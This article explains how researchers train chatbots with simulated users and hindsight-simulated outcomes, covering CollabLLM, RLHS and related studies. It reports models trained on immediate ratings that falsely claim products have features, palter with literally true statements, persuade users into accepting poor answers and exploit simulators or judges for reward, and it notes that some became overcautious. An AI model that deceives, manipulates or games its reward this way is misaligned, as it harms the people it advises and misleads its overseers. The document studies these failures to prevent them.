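Here *h* is the conversation so far, *m* is the candidate reply, and *R* is the score of a whole conversation, given the user's goal. The researchers set *w* to 2 and simulated three continuations per candidate. Each candidate therefore requires up to 12 extra messages, half from the simulator and half from the assistant.

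CollabLLM's reward closely resembles the Q-function that Spotify's researchers could not learn for a single banner. But a conversation is much shorter than the two months of listening they had to measure, and a simulator can replay it from the same point any number of times. Replaying also avoids a weakness of the study of harmful chat logs, where differences between users could explain why some conversations ran longer. CollabLLM tests every candidate reply on the same simulated user at the same point in the conversation, so any difference in scores comes from the replies or from chance.

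The score of a whole conversation has three parts:

R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a reference, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests. The second part penalises the amount that the user has to read and write, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers set the penalty per token, λ, to 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and maths. The penalty for a thousand tokens is therefore 0.1 in a writing task and 0.5 in a coding task, where it reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens. For interactivity, a language model acts as a judge and scores the assistant from 0 to 1 on how well it engages with the user.

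Suppose the student's chatbot has two candidate replies, and a judge who sees only the reply would prefer the full draft:

| Reply | Score at once | Scores of three simulated endings | Multiturn-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 0.8 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Clarifying question | 0.5 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 |

The simulated student who gets the draft has to ask for several corrections. The first ending after the draft scores 0.4 for task success and 0.2 for interactivity, minus 0.2 for using 2,000 tokens, for a total of 0.4. The first ending after the clarifying question scores 0.5 for task success and 0.3 for interactivity, minus 0.1 for using 1,000 tokens, for a total of 0.7. Training on the average scores across the simulated endings favours the question, whereas myopic training would favour the draft.

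Three simulated endings give only a rough estimate of a reply's average score, especially when each ending is scored as a pass or a fail. Suppose one reply leads to working code 26% of the time and another 13% of the time. With three endings each, the better reply gets more passes 44% of the time, the two tie 40% of the time, and the worse reply gets more 16% of the time. When they tie, length and interactivity decide which reply the training favours.

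### Turning the scores into a trained assistant

Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play the user. They instructed it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and end the chat once it was satisfied. For writing tasks, the prompt also included a finished document that represented what the user wanted.

GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one being trained, wrote the candidate replies for the training data. The researchers kept the reply with the highest reward, added the simulated user's answer, and repeated the process at the next turn. They produced 500 conversations for each task, averaging about five turns, and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. One version learned to imitate the best replies, and another learned by DPO from pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies.

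The researchers then trained both versions further on their own replies, one with PPO and the other with DPO. This online training matters because a clarifying question is useful only if the assistant can use the answer. The first data set reflected how well GPT-4o would continue the conversation after asking a question, and the small model might do worse.

### Results on writing, code and maths

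The tests used three kinds of conversation, again with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. In the first, the assistant helped write a document, and the researchers compared the result with one of 100 articles from the website Medium. Their measure, BLEU, counts short sequences of words that two texts share. In the second, the assistant wrote programs for 600 coding problems, and in the third, it solved 200 difficult maths problems.

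The table compares the untrained model, the same model with instructions to ask useful questions, and the version trained with online DPO.

| Measure | Untrained | Told to ask questions | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: programs that passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
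| Code: tokens per conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Maths: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Documents: interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: interactivity, out of 100 | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Maths: interactivity, out of 100 | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report average relative gains of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity over the stronger of the two untrained baselines. The trained model solved 12 more coding problems out of 600 and 8 more maths problems out of 200, but it still failed on most of the problems in both sets. If the runs are treated as independent, each of these gaps is only about one standard error, so either could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that all four trained versions did better than the prompted model on all three tasks.

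The gains in interactivity are much larger, but the training rewarded interactivity directly. In the evaluation, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored interactivity and was told to give the highest mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". A model that has learned to ask questions will score well on that scale even if its questions don't help anyone. The training also rewarded task success, but a question can't help a program pass its tests unless the assistant uses the answer.

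To test whether lookahead itself made a difference, Wu and colleagues trained models for the writing task on several rewards. Three were immediate rewards, which used a judge's rating of the reply's helpfulness, task success alone, and the full formula without any simulated continuation. The others simulated *w* = 1, 2 or 3 further turns. Every model trained with lookahead did better than those trained on immediate rewards, and results generally improved as *w* grew. The comparison with the full formula without simulation is the most informative, because only the horizon differs. The researchers settled on two turns to balance performance against the computation that simulation requires.

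One coding conversation shows how the rewards can differ. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The user points this out, but the final program still fails. The trained model first asks about the user's preferences, and its final program passes. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the untrained model's first reply. Immediate task success was zero for both first replies, because the untrained model's code was faulty and the trained model hadn't written any yet. Only lookahead, which simulates the rest of the conversation, scored the trained model's question much higher.

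The trained model also asks questions when it doesn't need to. On Abg-CoQA, a set of clear and ambiguous questions, the version trained on code asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the untrained model, but also in 28% of the clear cases, up from 10%. At those rates, if fewer than a third of requests were ambiguous, most of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

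### The writing study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person wrote a blog post, a short piece of creative writing or a personal statement with help from one of the three assistants, in a conversation of at least eight turns. They rated the conversation every three turns, and at the end they rated the document and the whole interaction out of 10.

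Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people spent 10.4% less time, or about three minutes less in conversations that averaged 28 minutes. Of CollabLLM's users, 57% rated their document 9 or above, compared with 39% of the untrained model's users. One person complained that the untrained assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". CollabLLM's users liked questions that made them think, although one objected to repeating information they had already given.

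The margin was wider against the model told to ask questions. CollabLLM's users spent 15.6% less time than that model's users, one of whom reported getting the same questions over and over. This suggests that training taught CollabLLM something about when to ask that a fixed instruction did not.

These results are the best evidence for the method, since no part of the reward came from real people. But the participants picked a topic from a list, received a fixed payment, and had to continue for eight turns even if the first draft was fine. Someone applying to a university would care more about their personal statement and might have less patience for questions. The participants also gave their ratings as soon as the conversation ended, so the study measured their approval before anybody had read the blog post or judged the application.

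### Whether a language model can play the user

The score of a clarifying question depends on how users respond to it. In the essay example, the question scores 0.7 because every simulated student answers it. Suppose the conversation scores 0.2 when the student leaves without answering. The question then scores higher on average than the draft, which scores 0.4, only if more than 40% of students answer. If only 30% of real students would answer, the question's true average score is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35, and a simulator that always answers trains the assistant to ask the question when writing the draft would be better.

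Because people typing into a chatbot are often not the clear, thorough and cooperative writers that assistants are trained to be, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a separate model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation. They took about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT, and added to each a short summary of what the user was trying to do. The model learned to predict the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would end the conversation.

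Naous and colleagues compared where simulators and real users ended conversations, using a score that penalizes both missed and false endings. UserLM-8b scored 64 out of 100. None of the assistants prompted to simulate users scored more than 15, because they rarely ended conversations at all.

They also slipped out of the role. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in character only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer the question it was supposed to be asking. UserLM-8b stayed in character 94% of the time. When the assistant suggested changing the subject, GPT-4o kept to its original request 71% of the time and UserLM-8b 95% of the time.

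The choice of simulator changes how good an assistant appears to be. Naous and colleagues simulated 650 conversations in which GPT-4o, as the assistant, helped users with maths or programming. It got 74.6% of the tasks right when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

Some of that drop may come from the simulated user. UserLM-8b revealed about 76% of the details that the tasks required, against about 85% for GPT-4o, and it added its own demands far more often, such as an unusual name for a function. Real users also omit details and add demands, but nobody can tell whether 57.4% is closer to the result they would get or too low without testing them on the same 65 tasks.

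### Assistants trained against different simulators

A simulator can resemble people in many respects and still be useless for training, or differ from them in ways that don't matter. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested usefulness directly by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulated user.

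The simplest simulator was a language model given a role-playing prompt adapted from CollabLLM's. The most elaborate role-playing version started with a real person's message and then played a randomly chosen type of user, such as an impatient one. The last simulator was the same model fine-tuned on about 269,000 WildChat conversations, much as UserLM-8b was. Each simulated conversation lasted up to five turns, and two other language models judged how well the assistant had served the user.

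For comparison, Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator. This assistant saw the start of a real conversation, wrote one reply and received a score for that reply, as in ordinary RLHF.

The researchers then counted how many checklist items each assistant satisfied on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult requests from real users. They also had the judges score each assistant out of 100 in new conversations with the simulators, and measured how often people preferred the assistant to the untrained one.

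| Trained with | WildBench items satisfied | Score with simple role-player | Score with fine-tuned user | Preferred by people to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Simple role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Elaborate role-player | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned user | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |
| Single replies, no simulator | 61.0% | 87.8 | 80.9 | not tested |

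Training with the simple role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points when it talked to that same simulator and by 12 points when it talked to the fine-tuned one, but the gain disappeared when it talked to people. Testing the assistant only with the simulator it was trained with would therefore have greatly overstated the benefit of the training.

In the human study, 283 people did writing tasks modelled on those of Wu and colleagues. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one and continued from there. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% of those with the assistant trained with the simple role-player.

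This seems to conflict with CollabLLM's study, in which training with a role-player did please people. But CollabLLM started from a larger model, compared results with a reference solution and penalised length, whereas Suh and colleagues relied on judges' scores. They also asked people to choose between two replies, which may have hidden some benefits of planning ahead. That choice reflects an immediate reaction, and someone who sees a complete draft beside a useful question may well choose the draft.

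Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the elaborate role-player with newer ones, including one more than twice as large, but the resulting assistants were not significantly better. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters did help, raising the share of WildBench items satisfied from 61.5% to 64.8%. They suggest that a larger role-player only writes more fluently, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates people more closely.

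The comparison with single-reply training is less favourable to simulation. On WildBench, the assistant trained without a simulator beat every assistant trained with a role-player. Only the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator consistently matched or beat it, scoring about the same on WildBench and between 0.9 and 2.2 points higher with each of five simulated users.

Each test favours an assistant trained under similar conditions. WildBench judges the assistant's next reply in a fixed conversation, which is the situation the single-reply assistant trained in. Its score can't reflect an earlier question that made the later answer possible. Scores from the simulated conversations can, but they favour an assistant trained against simulated users, especially one trained against a similar simulator. A test with people might have settled which advantage matters more, but Suh and colleagues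 did not include the single-reply assistant in their human study.

### Simulators that rate replies and reach decisions

Suh and colleagues needed separate judges because their simulated users only wrote messages. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built simulators that also rate the assistant. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden note with the user's thoughts, a rating from 1 to 5 and a few labels, such as whether the assistant followed the instructions.

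WildChat contains no such notes, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer about 239,000 of them from the conversations. The satisfaction ratings that the simulator learned to reproduce are therefore one model's estimates. On 909 conversations that people had rated themselves, the simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with theirs, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models of the same sizes that were only prompted. That is an improvement, but ratings with such a modest correlation will often rank two conversations in the wrong order.

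The researchers then used the ratings as the reward for training a small assistant. It satisfied 41.4% of WildBench's checklist items, up from 28.8% before training. Training with the same simulator and a separate judge gave 41.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The main benefit of omitting the judge was that training took less than half the computation. An assistant trained with an ordinary role-player and a judge reached 39.8%, so the advantage of a realistic simulator was much smaller here than in Suh and colleagues' experiment. Neither comparison involved people talking to the trained assistants.

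These ratings also ignore mistakes that the user lacks the knowledge to spot, because the instructions to Gemini excluded them and limited the user's thoughts to things a user could notice, such as a missing section. This makes the simulated ratings more realistic, but a reward made from them, like a thumbs-up, doesn't penalize the assistant for a confident false statement that users would believe.

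Realistic messages don't guarantee realistic decisions either. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated customers who talk to businesses on a mobile app. About 51% of real customers left their contact details, which counted as conversion. When leading language models were prompted to play the same customers, the conversion rate ranged from 6% to 80% depending on the model.

Fine-tuning on real customers' messages didn't solve the problem, since only 12% of the resulting simulated customers left their details. Yet their messages were fairly lifelike. People shown a real and a simulated conversation picked out the real one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and over 98% when a prompted model played the customer. Simulators like UserLM-8b may have the same problem, since they also learn by predicting one message at a time.

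Chen and colleagues therefore added a second stage of training. Claude 4.5 Sonnet first estimated how interested each real customer was at every turn. The simulator then held whole conversations with the app's assistant and earned rewards for ending at the same level of interest as the real customer and for passing through similar levels along the way. The comparison allows for differences in pace, so if a real customer's interest goes 1, 2, 3 and the simulated customer's goes 1, 1, 2, 3, the simulator loses only a little reward for the extra turn.

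After this stage, 50.5% of simulated customers left their details, and the simulator predicted the matching real customer's decision 79% of the time. People could no longer tell its conversations from real ones. The researchers have so far used the simulator to compare assistants and leave training for future work. An assistant trained on simulated conversions would learn to get people's contact details, whether or not those people benefited.

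### Compounding errors and exploited simulators

Even a good simulator becomes less reliable as a conversation goes on, because each simulated message becomes part of the history for the next one. Suppose 10% of a simulator's messages are ones that no real user would send in that situation. Then 90% of the simulated conversations are still realistic after one turn, 81% after two, and 59% after five. The real decline may be faster, because an odd message can prompt an odd reply from the assistant, and the simulator then has to respond to a situation unlike any in its training data.

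Training makes this worse by changing the assistant. A simulator trained on conversations with ChatGPT learns how people react to ChatGPT's replies. As the new assistant develops different habits, such as asking three questions in a row, the simulator's training data contains fewer examples of people reacting to similar replies.

The assistant can also learn to exploit the simulator, because training favours replies that score well even if they do so only because the simulator reacts unrealistically. This could happen in CollabLLM's writing task, where the simulated user's prompt contains the finished article. An assistant could learn to ask questions that draw out the article's wording, sentence by sentence, which a real student couldn't supply for an essay that hasn't been written yet. The prompt tells the simulator not to copy the article, but GPT-4o's habit of answering its own questions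 suggests that such instructions are weak. Wu and colleagues don't report that this happened, and their results with people suggest that the model learned more than how to exploit the simulator.

The danger is greater when the simulator also provides the reward. CollabLLM checks the final result against a reference, so an assistant gains little by persuading the simulated user to accept a poor answer. If the reward is the simulated user's rating, the assistant can raise it through persuasion, as happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Dropping the separate judge reduces computation but also removes a check on the simulator's mistakes.

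Suh and colleagues propose starting each simulation from a point in a real conversation and continuing for only a few turns, so that the history is mostly real and errors have little time to accumulate. But an assistant trained on simulations of only one or two turns may never learn the value of a question that helps in the fifth. They also suggest occasionally releasing the assistant to some real users and retraining the simulator on their conversations, although this brings back some of the reliance on real users that simulation was meant to avoid.

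### Where the simulation stops

CollabLLM's simulated users keep the same goal, and the reward measures success against it. This prevents one of the failures in Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender, because an assistant can't raise its task score by changing what the user wants. The fixed goal also makes the simulated users simpler than real ones. Wu and colleagues point out that people often begin with only a rough idea of what they need. The student may discover what she thinks about optimism by arguing with the first draft, and there is no finished essay to compare hers with.

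The reward also leaves out everything that happens after the conversation. It stays the same if the student's essay gets a poor mark. A program that passes its tests today gets full marks even if it loses a customer's data next month, and the assistant gets no more reward when a student learns to write than when they copy and paste. Increasing *w* would only add more messages to the simulation. To count these later effects, designers would have to simulate what happens after the user closes the chat.

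## RLHS and rating advice after its outcome is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that help people choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Their method is called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). Before anyone rates the advice, a language model simulates what the user decides and how it turns out, whereas CollabLLM simulates the rest of the conversation. A rating given after the outcome of a decision is known or simulated is called hindsight feedback.

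### Foresight value and hindsight value

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a chat hasn't seen the product yet, so the rating depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out. That expectation comes largely from what the chatbot has just written. A chatbot trained on such ratings can therefore get higher ratings by making customers too hopeful.

Liang and colleagues express this with two quantities. Let *z* be the customer's state of mind after the chat, and let EU(s, z) be the utility to expect if the facts are *s* and the customer acts on *z*. Then:

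foresight value = sum over possible facts s of (probability the customer gives to s, given z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = sum over possible facts s of (probability the world model gives to s) × EU(s, z)

The chatbot's words change *z*, which appears twice in the foresight value because it affects both what the customer believes about the product and what the customer does. In the hindsight value, *z* affects only what the customer does, provided that the designers keep the conversation out of the prompt for the world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. The chatbot can then raise the hindsight value only by leading the customer to a choice that the world model predicts will turn out better.

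The paper's main example is a customer who insists on a television with 8K resolution, in a shop where none of the three televisions has it. The utility is −1 for an item that fails the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable item, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Suppose that after a false claim the customer is 90% sure of getting 8K at the best price:

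| Chatbot's reply | Customer's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims that two sets have 8K | Buys the cheaper of the two | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 | −1 |
| States that none of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight favours the false claim by 0.8, while training on hindsight favours honesty by 1.

The world model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. If it gives the set a 20% chance of having 8K, the false claim still scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The score becomes positive only when the world model puts the chance above one half.

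The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after *N* steps, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10. The error can be as large as 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps of hindsight and 0.05 after fifty. This bound covers only the error from stopping too soon and assumes that the outcomes up to that point are right.

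### From a false claim to a training example

Each scenario in the shop offers three products from one of ten categories, such as televisions, laptops and refrigerators. Each product has a price and eight features, and each feature has a good value, a bad value or no stated value. The chatbot sees all of this, but the customer never sees the features and in some scenarios doesn't see the prices either.

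One training example takes five steps:

1. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer chooses one of the three products or decides to buy nothing.
3. The world model produces the outcome, for example that the new television doesn't have 8K.
4. The same customer goes through the same process with a second shop's chatbot.
5. Knowing both outcomes, the customer picks the shop that gave the better service.

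The comparison in step 5 then serves as training data, as a rater's choice between two replies does in ordinary RLHF. The researchers' version of the standard method leaves out step 3. They call it RLHF, although a language model supplied its ratings too.

In most of the experiments, the customer learned only about the product they had bought, which the researchers call partial hindsight. With oracle hindsight, the customer got all the outcome information.

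Llama-3.1-70B, a large Meta model, played the customer and served as the world model. The researchers trained two smaller Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the chatbots, trying both PPO and DPO. For each kind of advice, they generated 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 scenarios for testing.

To check its simulated customer, RLHS had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops. The model picked the majority's favourite every time and matched people's purchasing decisions 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true match rate of about 70%.

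### High ratings and bad purchases

Training on immediate ratings made customers happier with the chatbot but left them with worse purchases. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Training | Rating, DPO | Utility, DPO | Rating, PPO | Utility, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
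| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Since no purchase can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their one requirement. PPO harmed customers significantly more than DPO when the feedback was immediate. PPO keeps generating new replies and raising their scores, so it may have had more opportunity to exploit the customers' forecasts.

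Hindsight made the utility positive, but still far below the best possible average. If good, bad and missing values are equally common, about 70% of scenarios contain at least one suitable product, so a perfect adviser with a sensible customer would have an average utility of about 0.70.

The other two settings had the same structure. In one, a diner might want fresh pasta, and in the other, a student might want a course with a certificate. In both settings, training Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility, and RLHS improved utility.

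*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later examined what these models had learned from immediate feedback. It used the shop scenarios and controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product, which would please the customer most if it had the desired feature. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had that feature.

| What the chatbot knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | After training on immediate feedback |
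|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same facts and used its answer probabilities as a measure of its beliefs. Training had changed these beliefs much less than the model's claims, so it had mainly weakened the link between the two. Better product information alone would therefore not make such a model honest.

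Training also made paltering more common. Paltering means misleading people with statements that are literally true, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In a regression predicting customers' utility, a paltering reply was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, more than the 0.53 for claims without evidence. The regression doesn't prove that paltering caused the losses, but it suggests that a filter for false statements would miss much of the harm. Hindsight feedback can penalise misleading true statements as well as lies, as long as the rater learns that the purchase was bad.

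### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. Both versions had been trained by DPO with simulated customers, one using immediate feedback and the other using partial hindsight. In each of ten randomly chosen shop scenarios, ten people used the first version and ten used the second.

Participants saw the list of products and a requirement the researchers had set. They could ask about the feature or the price, or decide right away. After deciding, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

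| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before buyers learned what they had bought, they rated the RLHF and RLHS chatbots almost identically. An A/B test would need about 6,200 people in each group to detect a true difference of 0.05 points, and the chatbot that gave worse advice would have the higher rating. After buyers learned what they had bought, the RLHF chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point, while the RLHS chatbot's barely changed.

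The paper's averages and standard deviations also allow a rough estimate of how many people were misled. About half of those who used the RLHF chatbot must have bought an unsuitable product, compared with 6% to 15% of those who used the RLHS chatbot.

The study had 200 participants but only ten scenarios, and the researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so everybody who asked the same question in the same scenario read the same answer. The reported p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility, are what one gets by treating the participants as independent. An earlier version of *RLHS* reports that the RLHF chatbot made false claims in 80% of scenarios and the RLHS chatbot in 0%, which presumably means eight scenarios against none. If both chatbots were equally prone to false claims, all eight would come from the RLHF one about once in 256 tries. The result is therefore still unlikely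 to be luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the p-values suggest.

Because the chatbot's replies were prepared in advance, participants also couldn't argue with it, ask how sure it was or catch it in a contradiction. They weren't spending their own money, and the median session lasted 4 minutes 54 seconds. Moments after choosing a fictional television, they read a line of text about it, which served as "hindsight". A real buyer might discover weeks later that the television lacked 8K, or never notice.

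### Truthfulness outside the shop

Liang and colleagues trained the models only on shopping, but also ran them through standard tests of truthfulness. The RLHS model was more accurate than the RLHF model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on two other collections of tests, HaluEval and TrustLLM.

| Test | Before training | RLHF | RLHS |
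|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: spotting made-up answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval: spotting made-up content in dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval: spotting made-up content in summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM: average accuracy on hallucination tasks | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM: change of answer to suit the user (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |

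The RLHS model did best on every measure, but several of its gains over the original model are small. HaluEval answers are yes or no, so guessing would score 0.50. On the question-answering task, RLHS improved on the original model by one percentage point while RLHF reduced it to the level of guessing, so the advantage of RLHS over RLHF there comes mostly from avoiding the damage done by immediate feedback.

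The largest gain was on TrustLLM's question-answering task, where accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.52. Simulated shopping contains none of the facts needed for these questions, so perhaps the model learned a general habit of claiming only what it has grounds for, since shoppers with hindsight reward a chatbot for admitting that a feature isn't specified.

That habit may not extend to advice. These tests have correct answers, and none of them measures whether a person who followed the model's advice was better off.

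### Outcomes the customer never learns about

Liang and colleagues give an example where partial hindsight failed. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks and can't see the prices. Option A has the racks and costs $950, option B has them and costs $770, and the information on option C doesn't specify whether it has them. The RLHS chatbot claims that only A is suitable.

The customer buys A, finds that the racks adjust and has no reason to complain. The utility is 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1, but the rating can't reflect the missing 0.19 because the customer never hears of B. The customer is like the investor who stays grateful for poor advice. Oracle hindsight could reveal the cheaper dishwasher, but in real life people seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

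People who buy nothing present a similar problem, because in the human study they got no new information before their second rating. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no television has 8K, she leaves with a utility of 0 when she could have had 1, and still thinks the chatbot saved her from a bad purchase. Feedback of this kind penalises bad purchases but not missed good ones, so it could make an adviser too cautious. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model that could no longer benefit from false confirmations learned to talk people out of booking.

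The world model could fill some of these gaps by simulating each option the customer turned down and showing the rater all the results. That takes three simulations for a choice among three dishwashers, but when a woman is deciding whether to leave her job, the options are hard to list and each one depends on dozens of later decisions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for complex decisions with many stages.

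### When the world model is wrong

The paper argues that errors in the world model do little harm because they don't depend on what the chatbot writes, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation. In one test, the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7B, which simulated outcomes less accurately. With PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate feedback.

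This is less reassuring than it looks, because whether a television has 8K is easy to simulate. The earlier version describes the outcome as "ground truth information" that the system supplies. A world model that has the product's specifications, or can infer them, only has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly more than half the time.

The argument also has a gap, because the chatbot can steer customers towards products that the world model overrates, even though it can't change the world model's errors. Suppose that the world model was trained on a lot of advertising and gives one brand's televisions a 70% chance of having 8K, when only 10% of them do. Recommending that brand scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the simulation, but the true average for customers is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Training will favour the recommendation over an honest "none of these", which scores 0. An error that is small when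 averaged over all products can therefore do a lot of damage if the chatbot learns to recommend the affected products.

The danger is probably greatest when the same model writes the advice and simulates the outcome. If Llama wrongly treats a herbal remedy as safe to take with a blood thinner, it may recommend the remedy and then simulate a healthy patient. The rater sees a good outcome, and training reinforces the mistake. This can happen without any deception, because the same error affects both the advice and the simulation. The shop experiment couldn't reveal this problem because the chatbot's prompt contained the relevant facts.

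*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) deals with the general case. It proposes choosing a simulator by its error on the policy that exposes its worst fault, instead of by its average accuracy:

choose the simulator that minimises (over all policies, the largest gap between true value and simulated value)

The paper notes that nobody can calculate this gap directly for a reward model, so designers have to sample it by collecting human feedback. Designers of an RLHS system could similarly try the new chatbot on some real customers and retrain the world model where its simulated outcomes differ most from the real ones, much as Suh and colleagues suggest for user simulators.

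Experiments with other simulators have had mixed results. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) used a language model to imitate office software and trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant on the imitation. On a benchmark of office tasks, the assistant scored 64.7 on tasks involving two applications and 34.5 on tasks involving three. When trained on the real software, it scored 60.8 and 28.6. The simulation may have helped because its error messages were more informative. For example, one message said that a meeting overlapped with lunch, where the real software returned only a fixed message.

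*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes training robots in simulation with a learned model that judges whether they have succeeded. The judge the researchers adopted helped, though less than the true success signal. With the designs they rejected, further training on the judge's signal made the robot worse at the real task. A learned judge that is good enough for a short training run can therefore be harmful in a longer one.

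### When the advice shapes the rating

In RLHS, the world model that simulates the outcome doesn't see what the chatbot said, but the rater does. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that every new 8K television shows a 4K picture until an update next spring. The television arrives with a 4K picture, and the customer is satisfied because he is waiting for the update. The simulated outcome was correct, but the rating again depends on a forecast that the chatbot inflated.

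This can happen whenever some consequences come after the simulation ends. A longer simulation would expose the lie about the update, but not an excuse that no later event disproves.

Designers could avoid the problem by calculating the utility directly from the outcome instead of asking for a rating. RLHS used ratings even though a formula for utility was available in the shop, because the method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a formula.

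The theory also assumes that the customer's wants are fixed, as the earlier version states explicitly. In the shop, the prompt gives the simulated customer an "absolute requirement", so the chatbot gains little by trying to change it. A chatbot might persuade a real customer that he doesn't need 8K, and he might then buy a 4K set and be happy with it. He would give a high hindsight rating, but his utility would be −1 under the paper's measure, which uses his original requirement.

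A change like this is a preference shift, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender, and hindsight does nothing to prevent it. Judging the outcome by what he wanted before the chat would penalise good persuasion too, as the baseline of initial tastes does. For example, if he sits too far from the screen to see the difference, the assistant would advise him best by talking him out of 8K.

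### Asking people to look further ahead

Liang and colleagues published *RLHS* in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Other researchers have tried asking raters explicitly about the long run, which takes fewer resources than simulating outcomes.

The wording of a question can change which advice people prefer. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), people compared replies to requests for personal advice. They viewed OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 similarly when asked which reply was best overall, but preferred GPT-4o when asked about long-term benefit. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a study in which raters rank advice twice, first by what the person asking would most want now and then by what would help in the longer term.

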